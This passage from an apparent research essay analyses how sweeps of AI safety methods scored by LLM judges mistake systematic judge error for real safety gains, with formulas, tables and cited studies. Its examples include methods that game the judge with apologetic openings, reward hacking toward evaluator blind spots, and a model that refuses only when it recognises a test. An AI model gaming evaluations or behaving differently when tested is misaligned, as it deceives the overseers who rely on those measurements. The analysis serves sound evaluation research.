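Here f is the fraction of the population in the data and σ is the standard deviation of the answers. The term ρ_R is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the data. In a truly random sample, this correlation is zero on average.

Meng used a large survey from before the 2016 US presidential election to estimate this correlation at about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. With answers from 1 per cent of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, even this small correlation produces an error of about 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. The usual margin of error for a sample that large is less than 0.07 points. A random sample of about 400 people would have been just as accurate.

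The paradox appeared again during the pandemic. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined two surveys of first-dose vaccination among American adults, with about 250,000 and 75,000 responses a week. Both overestimated uptake, even though they were far larger than an ordinary opinion poll.

The comparison with a sweep is close but not exact, because Meng's formula deals with who ends up in the data and assumes that the recorded answers are correct. A benchmark with unrepresentative requests has a similar selection problem, which contributes to b. A judge that misreads apologies also contributes to b, but its fault is what survey researchers call response bias, which Meng sets aside as a much harder problem.

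Sampling noise can even be absent. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a series of program updates for a benchmark with a time limit on each task. With 100 tasks, the original program solves them all but always exceeds the limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast on one task and breaks it on another, so the score rises by one while the number of tasks the program can solve, regardless of time, falls by one. After 50 updates, the score is 50 and the program can solve only 50 tasks.

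In the notation used here, each update has μ = 1, θ = −1 and b = 2, measured in tasks, and ε = 0. A rule that makes no errors about the score accepts all 50 updates, and none of them is designed to deceive it. The construction proves only that such a sequence is possible, not how often one occurs. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically re-evaluating with a longer time limit, which would reveal this loss immediately, while repeating the benchmark with the original limit would never reveal it.

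### The limit with unlimited data

The example of 1,000 methods sets the number of metric-only methods by hand. Suppose instead that the safety effect θ and the metric effect μ are jointly normal across interventions, each with mean zero, and that their correlation ρ describes how closely they agree. An intervention improves safety when θ > 0 and raises the metric when μ > 0, and each happens half the time. With unlimited data, researchers can accept exactly the interventions with μ > 0, so the ordinary false discovery rate is zero. The safety false discovery rate is the probability that θ ≤ 0 given that μ > 0.

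This probability has a neat geometric solution. Divide each effect by its standard deviation, which leaves its sign unchanged, and write

μ = G and θ = ρG + √(1 − ρ²) G′,

where G and G′ are independent standard normal variables. Plot each intervention as the point (G, G′). The cloud of points is round, so the probability of landing in a wedge with its tip at the centre depends only on the wedge's angle.

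One straight line through the centre separates positive from negative μ, and another does the same for θ. They are perpendicular to the arrows (1, 0) and (ρ, √(1 − ρ²)). The angle between those arrows is arccos(ρ), so the lines cross at that angle too. The points with μ > 0 and θ < 0 fill one wedge of angle arccos(ρ), which has probability arccos(ρ)/2π. Dividing by the probability that μ > 0, which is one half, gives

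safety false discovery rate = arccos(ρ)/π.

The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) use the same angle argument to prove Sheppard's formula for the probability that two correlated normal variables differ in sign.

The correlation has a simple interpretation if b varies independently of θ. It then depends only on how widely the systematic errors spread in comparison with the safety effects:

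| Correlation ρ | Spread of b relative to spread of θ | Safety false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 33% |
| 0.71 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 14% |
| 0.988 | 0.16 | 5% |

These calculations are also illustrative. Even with a correlation of 0.9, one accepted intervention in seven would fail to improve safety. For that share to fall to 5 per cent, the systematic error would have to vary less than a sixth as much as the safety effect.

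The actual rate can be higher than the table shows. In the sweep of 1,000 methods, the correlation between θ and μ is about 0.58 if all the real gains are the same size. The formula gives 30 per cent for that correlation, but the actual rate was about twice as high, because only a tenth of the methods improved safety and the normal model assumes that half do. The model can also overstate the risk, since researchers may require a large metric effect rather than any positive one, which lowers the risk under a normal distribution. False discovery control does not impose this requirement, because it tests only whether μ is above zero.

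### Repeating the test

Rerunning the accepted methods on fresh requests removes flukes and exposes methods that a search has fitted to particular test items. One could object that a careful team would do this and keep only the methods that succeed again.

But if the new requests are of the same kind and the same judge scores them, the second result is

X′ = θ + b + ε′.

The two results differ only in their noise (X − X′ = ε − ε′), so their agreement is evidence only about that noise.

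Suppose the team reruns the 234 accepted methods on another 875 requests and keeps those with a p-value below 0.05. About 87 of the 90 safer methods and 131 of the 135 metric-only methods pass again. Fewer than one of the nine flukes is likely to remain, as intended in a replication, but the safety false discovery rate falls only from 62 to 60 per cent. A metric-only method with a 6-point gain is exactly as likely to replicate as a safer method with the same gain, so passing the second test cannot distinguish them.

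A rerun with a different judge, or with requests that someone else collected in a different way, may have a different systematic error. If one judge misclassifies apologies as refusals, a method that exploits this error may gain nothing under the other judge. The rerun is less useful the more errors the two measurements share. Two judges that both misclassify apologies as refusals would agree on the same wrong result.

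### Testing the safety effect itself

The other objection is that the researchers chose the wrong null hypothesis, and that the guarantee would cover safety if they tested θ ≤ 0 instead of μ ≤ 0.

Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate for any set of hypotheses, provided that each has a valid p-value and the tests meet the dependence condition. But a valid p-value for θ ≤ 0 can fall below 0.05 at most 5 per cent of the time when θ is zero or negative. The apologetic method's ordinary p-value does so about 78 per cent of the time on 400 requests, so it is invalid for this null hypothesis, although it was valid for the original one.

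E-values have the same problem. The e-value from the earlier bet on a 6-point improvement averages 1 when μ = 0, but for the apologetic method on 400 requests it would average more than 300, even though θ is zero.

No calculation can extract a valid p-value for θ from the same scores without information about b, because the distribution of the scores depends on θ and b only through their sum. For example, a method with θ = 6 and b = 0 has the same probability of producing any given set of scores as an otherwise identical method with θ = 0 and b = 6.

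A valid 5 per cent test of θ ≤ 0 accepts the method with θ = 0 at most 5 per cent of the time. Because the scores have the same distribution for both methods, it also accepts the method with θ = 6 at most 5 per cent of the time. The same argument applies to a real improvement of any size and to any number of test items. If b can take any value, a valid test based on the metric alone is no better at finding real improvements than accepting one intervention in twenty at random.

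Researchers can resolve this only with separate evidence about b or θ. For example, if they had good grounds to believe that b never exceeds 2 points, they could test the null hypothesis μ ≤ 2, and rejecting it would be evidence that θ is above zero. Those grounds would have to come from another measurement, such as careful human labels on the answers of both the trained model and the baseline.

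## Which systematic errors survive a comparison with a baseline

A judge can score every model in a sweep wrongly and still measure each improvement over the baseline correctly, because an equal error on the model and the baseline cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Only a difference between the two errors contributes to b.

Let p₀ and p₁ be the true refusal rates of the baseline and the trained model in deployment, so that θ = p₁ − p₀. Let B₀ and B₁ be the amounts by which the metric overstates these rates. With unlimited data, the two scores are p₀ + B₀ and p₁ + B₁, and their difference is

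μ = θ + (B₁ − B₀), so b = B₁ − B₀.

In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) applies this identity to experiments that compare prompts. The identity comes from epidemiology, where researchers have known since the 1950s that a diagnostic test distorts a comparison between two groups if its error rates differ between them.

### Errors that cancel or shrink the effect

Suppose the judge wrongly counts 12 compliant answers as refusals for the baseline and another 12 for the trained model. With 400 requests per model, this adds 3 percentage points to each score. The offsets are equal, so b = 0.

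An equal number of errors would usually be a coincidence, because the number depends on how often each model refuses. A more realistic assumption is that the judge has the same error *rates* on both models. Its *sensitivity*, Se, is the share of true refusals that it marks as refusals. Its *specificity*, Sp, is the share of compliant answers that it marks as compliant. If the test requests are representative of those in deployment, a model with true refusal rate p has a judged rate of

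Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

The first term is the refusals that the judge labels correctly, and the second is the compliant answers that it wrongly labels as refusals. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that such a judge overrates models with a low true rate and underrates those with a high one. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the score equals the true rate when that rate is one third. A model that refuses 63 per cent of requests scores 58.55, and one that refuses 65 per cent scores 60.25. Both scores are more than four points too low, but the measured improvement is 1.7 points instead of 2, so b is only −0.3.

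In general, subtracting one judged rate from the other gives

μ = λθ, where λ = Se + Sp − 1.

This factor was 0.85 in the earlier example of a judge that shrinks every gain. As long as the judge is better than chance, λ is positive and the measured effect has the right sign. If the judge is the only source of systematic error, no method with θ ≤ 0 can have μ > 0, so false discovery control on the metric also controls the safety false discovery rate. The smaller effect reduces statistical power, and detecting it takes roughly 1/λ² times as many requests, which is 1.4 times as many at λ = 0.85 and four times as many at λ = 0.5.

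### Accuracy that depends on the intervention

Training can change how a model words its answers, and the judge may be more or less accurate on the new wording. Let ΔSe and ΔSp be the changes in sensitivity and specificity between the baseline's answers and the trained model's. The judged rates are

baseline: Se × p₀ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p₀)

trained model: (Se + ΔSe) × p₁ + (1 − Sp − ΔSp) × (1 − p₁).

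Subtract the baseline's rate from the trained model's. The terms without a Δ add up to λθ, as before, and the others remain:

μ = λθ + ΔSe × p₁ − ΔSp × (1 − p₁).

This is Schultzberg's formula in the notation used here. Schultzberg uses the letter b for the two Δ terms alone. As defined here, b = μ − θ also includes the shrinkage, so

b = (λ − 1)θ + ΔSe × p₁ − ΔSp × (1 − p₁).

In the table below, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the baseline, and the trained model's true refusal rate is 65 per cent. Effects are in percentage points.

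| Judge's accuracy on the trained model | θ | μ | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on the baseline | +2.0 | +1.70 | −0.30 |
| Sensitivity 3 points lower | +2.0 | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| Sensitivity 3 points higher | 0 | +1.95 | +1.95 |
| Sensitivity 3 points higher | −2.0 | +0.25 | +2.25 |

The second row is Schultzberg's example. The judge misses an extra 3 per cent of the true refusals, which make up 65 per cent of the answers, so the score loses 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points. The real improvement would have added only 1.70 points, so the method appears slightly harmful. With the opposite change in sensitivity, a method that does nothing gains 1.95 points, and a harmful one also appears to help.

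The apologetic method fits the same formula. Half of its answers comply with the request, and the judge misclassifies 12 per cent of those as refusals, so ΔSp = −0.12 and the method gains 0.12 × 50 = 6 points. A fall in specificity matters most for models that comply with many requests, because only compliant answers can be misclassified as refusals.

The two Δ terms together cannot exceed the larger of the changes in sensitivity and specificity. A team confident that neither changes by more than 3 points can therefore bound θ, but the bounds may be wide. Schultzberg calculates that for a measured effect of −0.25, the true effect could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

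### How much accuracy varies in practice

A judge's accuracy can differ by far more than three points between the models it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two other models' answers to the same biology questions. The λ defined above was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and only 0.09, hardly better than guessing, for Gemma 3 12B's. On mathematics questions the values were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40, and chance could explain the difference.

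A safety judge's accuracy can also vary with the model it is judging. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge classified answers to undisguised harmful requests correctly 45 per cent of the time when they came from Llama-3.1-8B and 58 per cent when they came from Gemma-27B. Those models belong to different families, whereas a sweep compares versions of a single model. Their answers are more alike, so the judge's accuracy probably varies less within a sweep.

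However, Crayton's experiment shows that a judge's errors can distort a comparison even when only the prompt changes. Crayton asked six models about nonexistent cities, films and scientists, then used different follow-up prompts. One neutrally asked the model to reconsider, and another expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. An automatic scorer, which combined rules with an LLM judge, marked whether each answer made an unsupported claim.

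Overall, the scorer agreed with the reference labels on 92 per cent of 288 answers, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6 to 33.3 per cent across six prompts. With only 48 answers per prompt, chance could account for that spread (p = 0.11).

A paired comparison of 300 matched cases gives firmer evidence. The confident prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims over the neutral one by 9.3 points using the scorer's labels and by 2.3 points using the reference labels, and the confidence interval for the second estimate included zero. The scorer's estimate was 7.0 points higher than the reference estimate (95 per cent interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons kept their direction, and one of those barely changed. The reference labels came from another language model, so the experiment measures a disagreement between automatic raters and cannot establish which was right.

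### Agreement with human scores

Researchers often justify using an LLM judge by reporting how well it agrees with people on a sample of answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses real essays to show why this agreement is not enough.

The data were 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English. Two trained raters had scored each essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six language models from six providers also scored the essays, and Arawjo averaged the models' scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, these averages agreed with the human scores at κ = 0.66, which is conventionally called "substantial agreement". Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version used here counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

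The topics did, however, differ significantly on the judge scores (p = 0.0002). Three of the six pairwise differences remained significant after the Holm correction, a stepwise refinement of Bonferroni. On a five-point scale, the judge scores were 0.15 points too high for essays on being busy and 0.06 too low for essays on distance learning. After a correction using the 120 human-scored essays, the topics no longer differed significantly (p = 0.31). A later section describes this kind of correction. Arawjo picked these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the example proves that such errors occur but is little evidence of how often.

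Averaging six judges did not prevent the error, because averaging removes only the errors that judges don't share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same problem with several kinds of harmful request, where the judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

Arawjo also simulated many comparisons in which the true scores did not differ but the judge was biased. Closer agreement between judge and human did not reliably reduce false positives. On rating scales, the false-positive rate was highest when weighted κ was between about 0.80 and 0.90, and fell to the intended 5 per cent only above 0.99. On continuous scores, it rose steadily with the correlation between judge and human. On pass-or-fail labels, it fell as agreement improved, but was still about 37 per cent at a κ of 0.81. When the simulated judge had no bias, the rate stayed near 5 per cent at every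 level of agreement.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that true scores have a standard deviation of one point and the same average in two groups of 200 answers. The judge overrates every answer in one group by 0.3 points and also makes random errors. A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level then gives:

| Standard deviation of the random errors | Agreement (weighted κ) | Chance of a false positive |
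|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 77% |
| 0 | 0.98 | 85% |

Agreement on individual answers depends mainly on the random errors, because the 0.3-point shift is small compared with the spread of the scores. When the random errors shrink, agreement rises, but the group averages also become more precise, which makes the shift easier to detect. Beyond 0.98, agreement can improve only if the shift shrinks, and then the false positives fall. Arawjo's peak comes at lower agreement, presumably because the simulations include larger shifts, which rule out the highest levels.

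These are false positives about θ and not about μ, so false discovery control leaves them in place.

### How safety methods change the judge's accuracy

Style is the easiest thing for training to change by accident. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in other styles. When it turned them into stories, human annotation of the new versions matched the original labels in every case. Four safety judges were less consistent. The error rates that Eiras and colleagues report imply these shares of answers judged safe:

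| Judge | Original answers | Same answers as stories | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 45% | 61% | +16 |
| ShieldGemma | 70% | 83% | +13 |
| WildGuard | 45% | 53% | +8 |
| LLaMA Guard | 46% | 42% | −4 |

The true share was 50 per cent throughout. A training method that had only this effect on style would gain 16 points under the HarmBench judge and lose 4 under LLaMA Guard. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the smaller changes could be due to chance. Few safety methods would change a model's style this much, and rewriting the same answers as bullet points changed the judges' error rates much less.

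Safety training often makes answers longer or more hedged. The human labelling rules in *A Coin Flip for Safety* count an answer as harmful if it largely complies with the request, even if it adds disclaimers. If a method teaches a model to put warnings around the same dangerous instructions, a judge that gives credit for warnings will record an improvement, even though the answers still count as harmful under these rules.

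A bias towards length can also hide an improvement. In a second demonstration, Arawjo constructed data in which new style rules made written feedback plainer, shorter and better by 1.5 points out of 25, while the judge favoured longer texts. The judge scored the feedback 0.08 points lower under the new rules. Its scores still agreed closely with the human labels, at 0.83 on a common measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

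A judge that errs mostly in one direction on individual answers can bias a comparison between models in either direction. *SARSteer* (2025) presents a method that steers models with audio input towards refusal. Its human check of 500 outputs found that the judge had flagged 43 safe answers as unsafe and missed only 3 unsafe ones. All 43 were refusals followed by harmless material, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous. *SARSteer* concludes that the judge, if anything, understates the method's benefit. This would be true if the steered model gave more of these misjudged refusals than the baseline, which is plausible for a method that produces refusals. But if the baseline gave more, the judge would overstate the benefit, and a count that pools both models' answers cannot show which model gave more.

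Judges' accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. A method that replaced some violent content with an equal amount of dangerous financial advice would therefore appear to make the model safer.

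A method can also make a model's mistakes resemble the judge's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family, because they accept wrong answers they would also have given. Training on text written by models in the judge's family could plausibly raise a score in this way, although the finding concerns factual accuracy, not safety.

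### Errors that a perfect judge would not remove

Even if the judge classifies every answer correctly, the metric can mismeasure the safety property because of the questions in the test and how the model responds to being tested.

Blanket refusal is an example. If the target is only that a model refuses harmful requests, a model that refuses everything has improved, however much this inconveniences its users. But developers usually want a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose they define the target as the average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered. A baseline that refuses half of the harmful requests and answers all the harmless ones averages 75 per cent, while a model that refuses everything averages 50 per cent. On a test with only harmful requests, however, the baseline scores 50 per cent and the model that refuses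 everything scores 100 per cent. A later section gives refusal figures from real sweeps.

Narrow coverage produces a similar error. Suppose that 80 per cent of the test requests use role-play to get past the model's refusals, but only 10 per cent of harmful requests in deployment do. A method trained on role-play examples raises the refusal rate on such requests by 10 points and lowers it by 2 points on all others. Then

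μ = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 points

θ = 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 points.

The method is slightly harmful, although every answer on the test has the correct label. If it had changed the refusal rate equally for both kinds of request, the unrepresentative mix would not have mattered. Errors from the choice of requests therefore cancel for methods with a uniform effect, but not for methods that work mainly on the kind of request that the test overrepresents.

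A model may also behave differently when the form of a request suggests a test. Suppose the baseline refuses 50 per cent of harmful requests on the benchmark and 45 per cent in deployment. If a method raises both rates by 10 points, the gap stays at 5 points and cancels in the comparison. But training on benchmark-like requests might teach the model to refuse more often only when requests look like the benchmark. It could then refuse 60 per cent on the benchmark and still 45 per cent in deployment, so μ = 10 and θ = 0.

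Human graders would not detect this error, because the answers on the test really are refusals. New requests in the same style would not reveal it either. Researchers would need to observe the model in deployment, or under conditions it cannot distinguish from deployment.

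## How selection enlarges systematic error after correction

Systematic error varies between interventions, and researchers keep the interventions with the highest scores. A score is the sum of θ, b and ε, so a high score is evidence that each of the three is high.

Suppose one die stands for the safety effect and another for the systematic error. Over many rolls, each averages 3.5, but among rolls that total 10 or more, each averages about 5.3. The second die is still fair, but keeping only the high totals favours high numbers on both dice.

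### Why correction does not change the winner

If every method has the same standard error, a larger observed gain always means a smaller p-value, so sorting 1,000 methods by p-value gives the same order as sorting them by gain. The Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg procedures both accept the methods above a cutoff in this list and differ only in where they set it. If either accepts any method, it accepts the one with the largest gain, which the researchers would have picked without correction.

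The order can change if standard errors differ, because a modest gain on 4,000 requests may have a smaller p-value than a larger gain on 400. An online procedure such as LORD can also fail to select the method with the highest score if its result arrives when little of the error budget remains. But neither effect depends on b, so the apologetic method still does as well as any other with the same gain.

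### The expected error of the winner

Suppose that θ, b and ε are independent and normally distributed across interventions, each with mean zero, and that the interventions are independent of one another. Their variances are τ² for θ, β² for b and σ²/n for ε, where σ²/n is the square of the standard error on n requests. The observed gain X then has variance

s² = τ² + β² + σ²/n.

The winner's expected systematic error follows in three steps:

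1. The covariance of b with X is β², because b is independent of θ and ε. The best prediction of b from X is therefore (β²/s²)X.
2. The remainder, b − (β²/s²)X, is uncorrelated with X. For normal variables this makes it independent of X, so choosing an intervention for its high X leaves the average remainder at zero.
3. The winner's X is s times the largest of m standard normal draws. If zₘ is the expected value of that largest draw, the winner's X averages s × zₘ.

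Putting these together gives

expected b of the winner = (β²/s²) × s × zₘ = (β²/s) × zₘ.

Replacing β² on the right with τ² gives the winner's expected safety effect, and replacing it with σ²/n gives its expected sampling noise. With τ = β = 1 and no noise, the results are:

| Interventions m | zₘ | Expected b | Expected θ | Expected metric effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
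| 100 | 2.51 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 5.4 |

The unit is one standard deviation of the safety effect. Systematic error averages zero across interventions here, yet the best of 1,000 overstates its safety effect by more than two units. This error grows slowly with the number of interventions, m, because zₘ increases roughly with the square root of the logarithm of m.

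Decision analysts call the noise part of this result the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the example Smith and Winkler used to introduce the idea in 2006. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models selection in hiring, peer review and machine learning, including the evaluators' lasting biases. The amount by which the winner is overrated then depends on the variance of the whole error, b and ε together. In this model, averaging helps little when judges share most of their biases. If the biases of twelve judges have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their scores reduces bias about as much as averaging the scores of 1.1 independent judges would.

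### More data and stricter thresholds

In the running example, suppose that safety effects and systematic errors both have a standard deviation of 2 points across the 1,000 methods. The formula then gives these averages for the winner, in percentage points:

| Requests | Standard error | Observed gain | θ | b | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| 1,600 | 1.25 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
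| 10,000 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |

Noise makes up almost half of the winner's gain at 400 requests, and more data removes it. But the systematic error b rises from 3.4 to 4.6 points, because with less noise the sweep more reliably selects methods with a large metric effect. The safety effect rises by the same amount, so b remains half of the metric effect.

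Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how fast the noise part shrinks as the set of test items grows. They had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as school mathematics, and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of items. The final score on that set exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Because the held-out items came from the same tasks, this comparison can reveal sampling noise but not b.

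Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that the systematic part of the error can remain even with unlimited data. They examine research that chooses a policy using a model fitted to past data, then predicts the policy's benefit with the same kind of model. Of the 55 papers they found in *Management Science* that used a fitted model to choose a policy, 53 evaluated the policy this way.

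A simulation tested the practice by placing refugees in cities where, by design, no placement rule could raise employment above the level of random assignment. The usual method still produced estimated gains of about 60 per cent, similar to the 22 to 75 per cent in published studies of refugee placement. Fitting a second model to separate data does not fix this error, because the two models can share a bias. The simulation does not prove that the published gains were false, and one of the original teams has since estimated its gains without relying on such a model.

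Researchers might instead demand a larger gain before accepting a method. Under the same normal assumptions, the average systematic error among methods with a gain above c is

E[b | X > c] = (β²/s) × h(c/s),

where h(z) is the average of a standard normal variable among draws above z. This average increases with z, so a stricter threshold raises the average b of the accepted methods. For the sweep with 400 requests, the approximate values are:

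| Rule | Gain needed | Methods accepted | Average θ | Average b | Average ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% | 4.1 | 138 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 5% | 7.7 | 21 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 9.7 | 5 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

Selection also raises the average noise in the accepted methods' scores, even though correction procedures are meant to guard against noise. The procedures limit how many methods with no metric effect are accepted, but they do not make the accepted methods' observed gains accurate. A team that reports the original scores of the five methods that passed Bonferroni correction will overstate their average safety effect by about eight points.

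### Why selection can still help

The same tables also give a good reason to run large sweeps. The safety effect grows in proportion to the systematic error, so the best of 1,000 methods on 400 requests has an expected safety effect of 3.4 points, compared with zero for a method picked at random. Under these assumptions, the winner has about a 98 per cent chance of improving safety.

Thomas and Kwa (2023) make this argument for normal variables in general in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. With normal variables, each additional unit of the proxy brings the same gain in the goal, though less than a full unit. "The proxy is inefficient, but it's not doomed," they write. They add that if the error is independent of the goal, selecting for high scores is never worse on average than choosing at random,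 whatever the distributions.

However, a random choice may be easy to beat. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites after the first improved accuracy on the held-out items. Suppose the average safety effect is −2 instead of zero, with τ = β = 1 and no noise. The best of 100 interventions then has an expected metric effect of 1.5 and an expected safety effect of −0.2. It is far safer than a typical candidate but slightly less safe than the baseline.

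### When large errors are commoner than large effects

θ and b grow in proportion because the density of the normal distribution falls quickly away from its centre. When both have a standard deviation of 1, a metric effect of 6 is far more likely to come from two moderate contributions of 3 than from a single contribution of 6. In a distribution with *heavy tails*, extreme values are much more common, and a very high total usually comes from one extreme contribution.

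A crude example has θ normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and b equal to zero for almost every intervention. One intervention in 500 exploits a flaw in the judge that adds 10 units to its score. There is no sampling noise. The winner's averages are:

| Interventions m | Metric effect | θ | Chance that the winner exploits the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2% |
| 100 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 18% |
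| 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 11.9 | 1.9 | practically 100% |

Enlarging the sweep from 100 to 1,000 interventions more than doubles the winner's expected score and cuts its safety effect by more than half. At 10,000, about twenty methods exploit the flaw and the safest of them wins, so the safety effect recovers. It recovers only because every flaw has the same size. If flaw sizes were heavy-tailed, enlarging the sweep would keep uncovering larger flaws.

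Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens in the limit. Their theorems treat selection as keeping everything with a score above a threshold t, which then rises indefinitely. In the notation used here, they assume that θ and b are independent, that θ has a finite mean, and that there is no separate sampling noise. The result depends on the tails:

- **Heavy-tailed error:** Suppose that a large sum of two independent draws of b almost always comes from one large draw, and that the tail of θ is thinner than the tail of b by more than a factor of t. The average θ of the selected interventions then returns to the average of all interventions, so very strong selection achieves nothing.
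- **Light-tailed error:** Suppose that, among errors above t, the share that also exceed t + 1 shrinks to zero as t grows, as it does for a normal distribution. If θ has no upper limit, the average θ of the selected interventions grows without limit.

The tails of b are hard to observe because extreme values are rare. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open model for rating answers, gave to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. But a search over training methods could find flaws that a random sample of ordinary texts would miss.

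*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes three possible outcomes. In the *benign* form, the goal rises to its maximum, but the score becomes steadily less informative about it among the selected cases. Normal variables usually behave this way, so the very highest scorers may all be good even though their order doesn't show which is safest. In the *weak* form, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum. In the *strong* form, it falls to its minimum. The paper reports that earlier work by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, which assumed independence, found the weak form when the error has heavy tails and the goal has light ones, with worse results when the tails were thicker.

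### When the error rises as safety falls

Interventions may also have to trade actual safety against the appearance of safety. Suppose every method has the same number of training examples. Each hundred examples of real refusals raise the true refusal rate by 2 points, while each hundred examples of apologetic openings raise the judged rate by 3 points through the judge's mistakes. The method with the largest effect on the metric then uses all its examples on apologetic openings and does not improve safety. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of difference in effort as one reason why training pushes models towards an evaluator's blind spots.

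If θ and b are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance c, the expected safety effect of an intervention with metric effect μ is

E[θ | μ] = μ × (τ² + c) / (τ² + β² + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi derive the same slope for very high thresholds. The slope becomes negative when c is below −τ², meaning that the systematic error falls by more than one point for each extra point of safety. This can happen only if b varies more than θ, which Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude by assuming that the goal has the larger variance.

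If τ = 1, β = 2 and the correlation between θ and b is −0.8, the highest-scoring of 1,000 interventions has an expected metric effect of 4.3 but an expected safety effect of −1.4. Choosing the highest scorer is therefore worse for safety on average than choosing at random, and the expected harm grows with the number of interventions tested.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case of the strong form in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. The goal follows an exponential distribution, so it is always positive. As the threshold rises, the average goal falls towards zero, and with one choice of the tail's shape, doubling a high threshold cuts it to about a quarter.

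Selection can also fail when b and θ are uncorrelated. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, θ has a standard normal distribution. When θ is between −1 and 1, b is normal with mean zero and variance 4; otherwise, b is zero. The error therefore averages zero at every level of safety, and its tails are light. Nearly all very high scores still come from interventions with θ between −1 and 1, because only those have errors that can raise their scores.

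Kwa and colleagues say the average θ in this example approaches zero. It actually approaches 1, because an intervention near the top of the range needs a smaller error to reach the same score. Their conclusion still holds, since the safety effect stops growing even as selection gets stricter.

### Four types of Goodhart effect

Selecting high scorers is only one way in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and its target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four. The examples from a sweep are new here:

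| Type | Mechanism | Example in a sweep | Does it involve sampling noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for its difference from the goal | The winner has a high b and a high ε | Yes, along with systematic error |
| Extremal | At extreme scores, the usual relation between proxy and goal breaks down | A judge that works on ordinary answers fails on very unusual ones | No |
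| Causal | An action changes the proxy without changing the goal in the usual way | A method teaches apologies, which the judge takes for refusals | No |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals exploits the choice of proxy | A model refuses only when it recognises a test, in order to pass it | No |

Manheim and Garrabrant describe the regressional type of Goodhart's law as selection for "noise", but they mean any difference between the proxy and the goal. They consider it unavoidable when the metric is inexact. A multiple-comparison procedure addresses only the sampling noise within this type. The other three types can occur even when scores are perfectly precise.

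Their example of the extremal type is a wind gauge that reads too low at speeds above those it was built for. Bastani and colleagues construct a more drastic example. In one version, an outcome rises steadily with the amount of treatment up to 99 per cent of the maximum, then drops sharply to zero. A straight line fitted to unlimited data has a typical error of less than 6 per cent of the best outcome. But the line is highest at the maximum treatment, where it predicts 99.5 per cent of the best outcome and the true outcome is zero.

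Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the causal type with a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without improving what the students have learned. They stress that this can happen even when the person acting understands the whole system.

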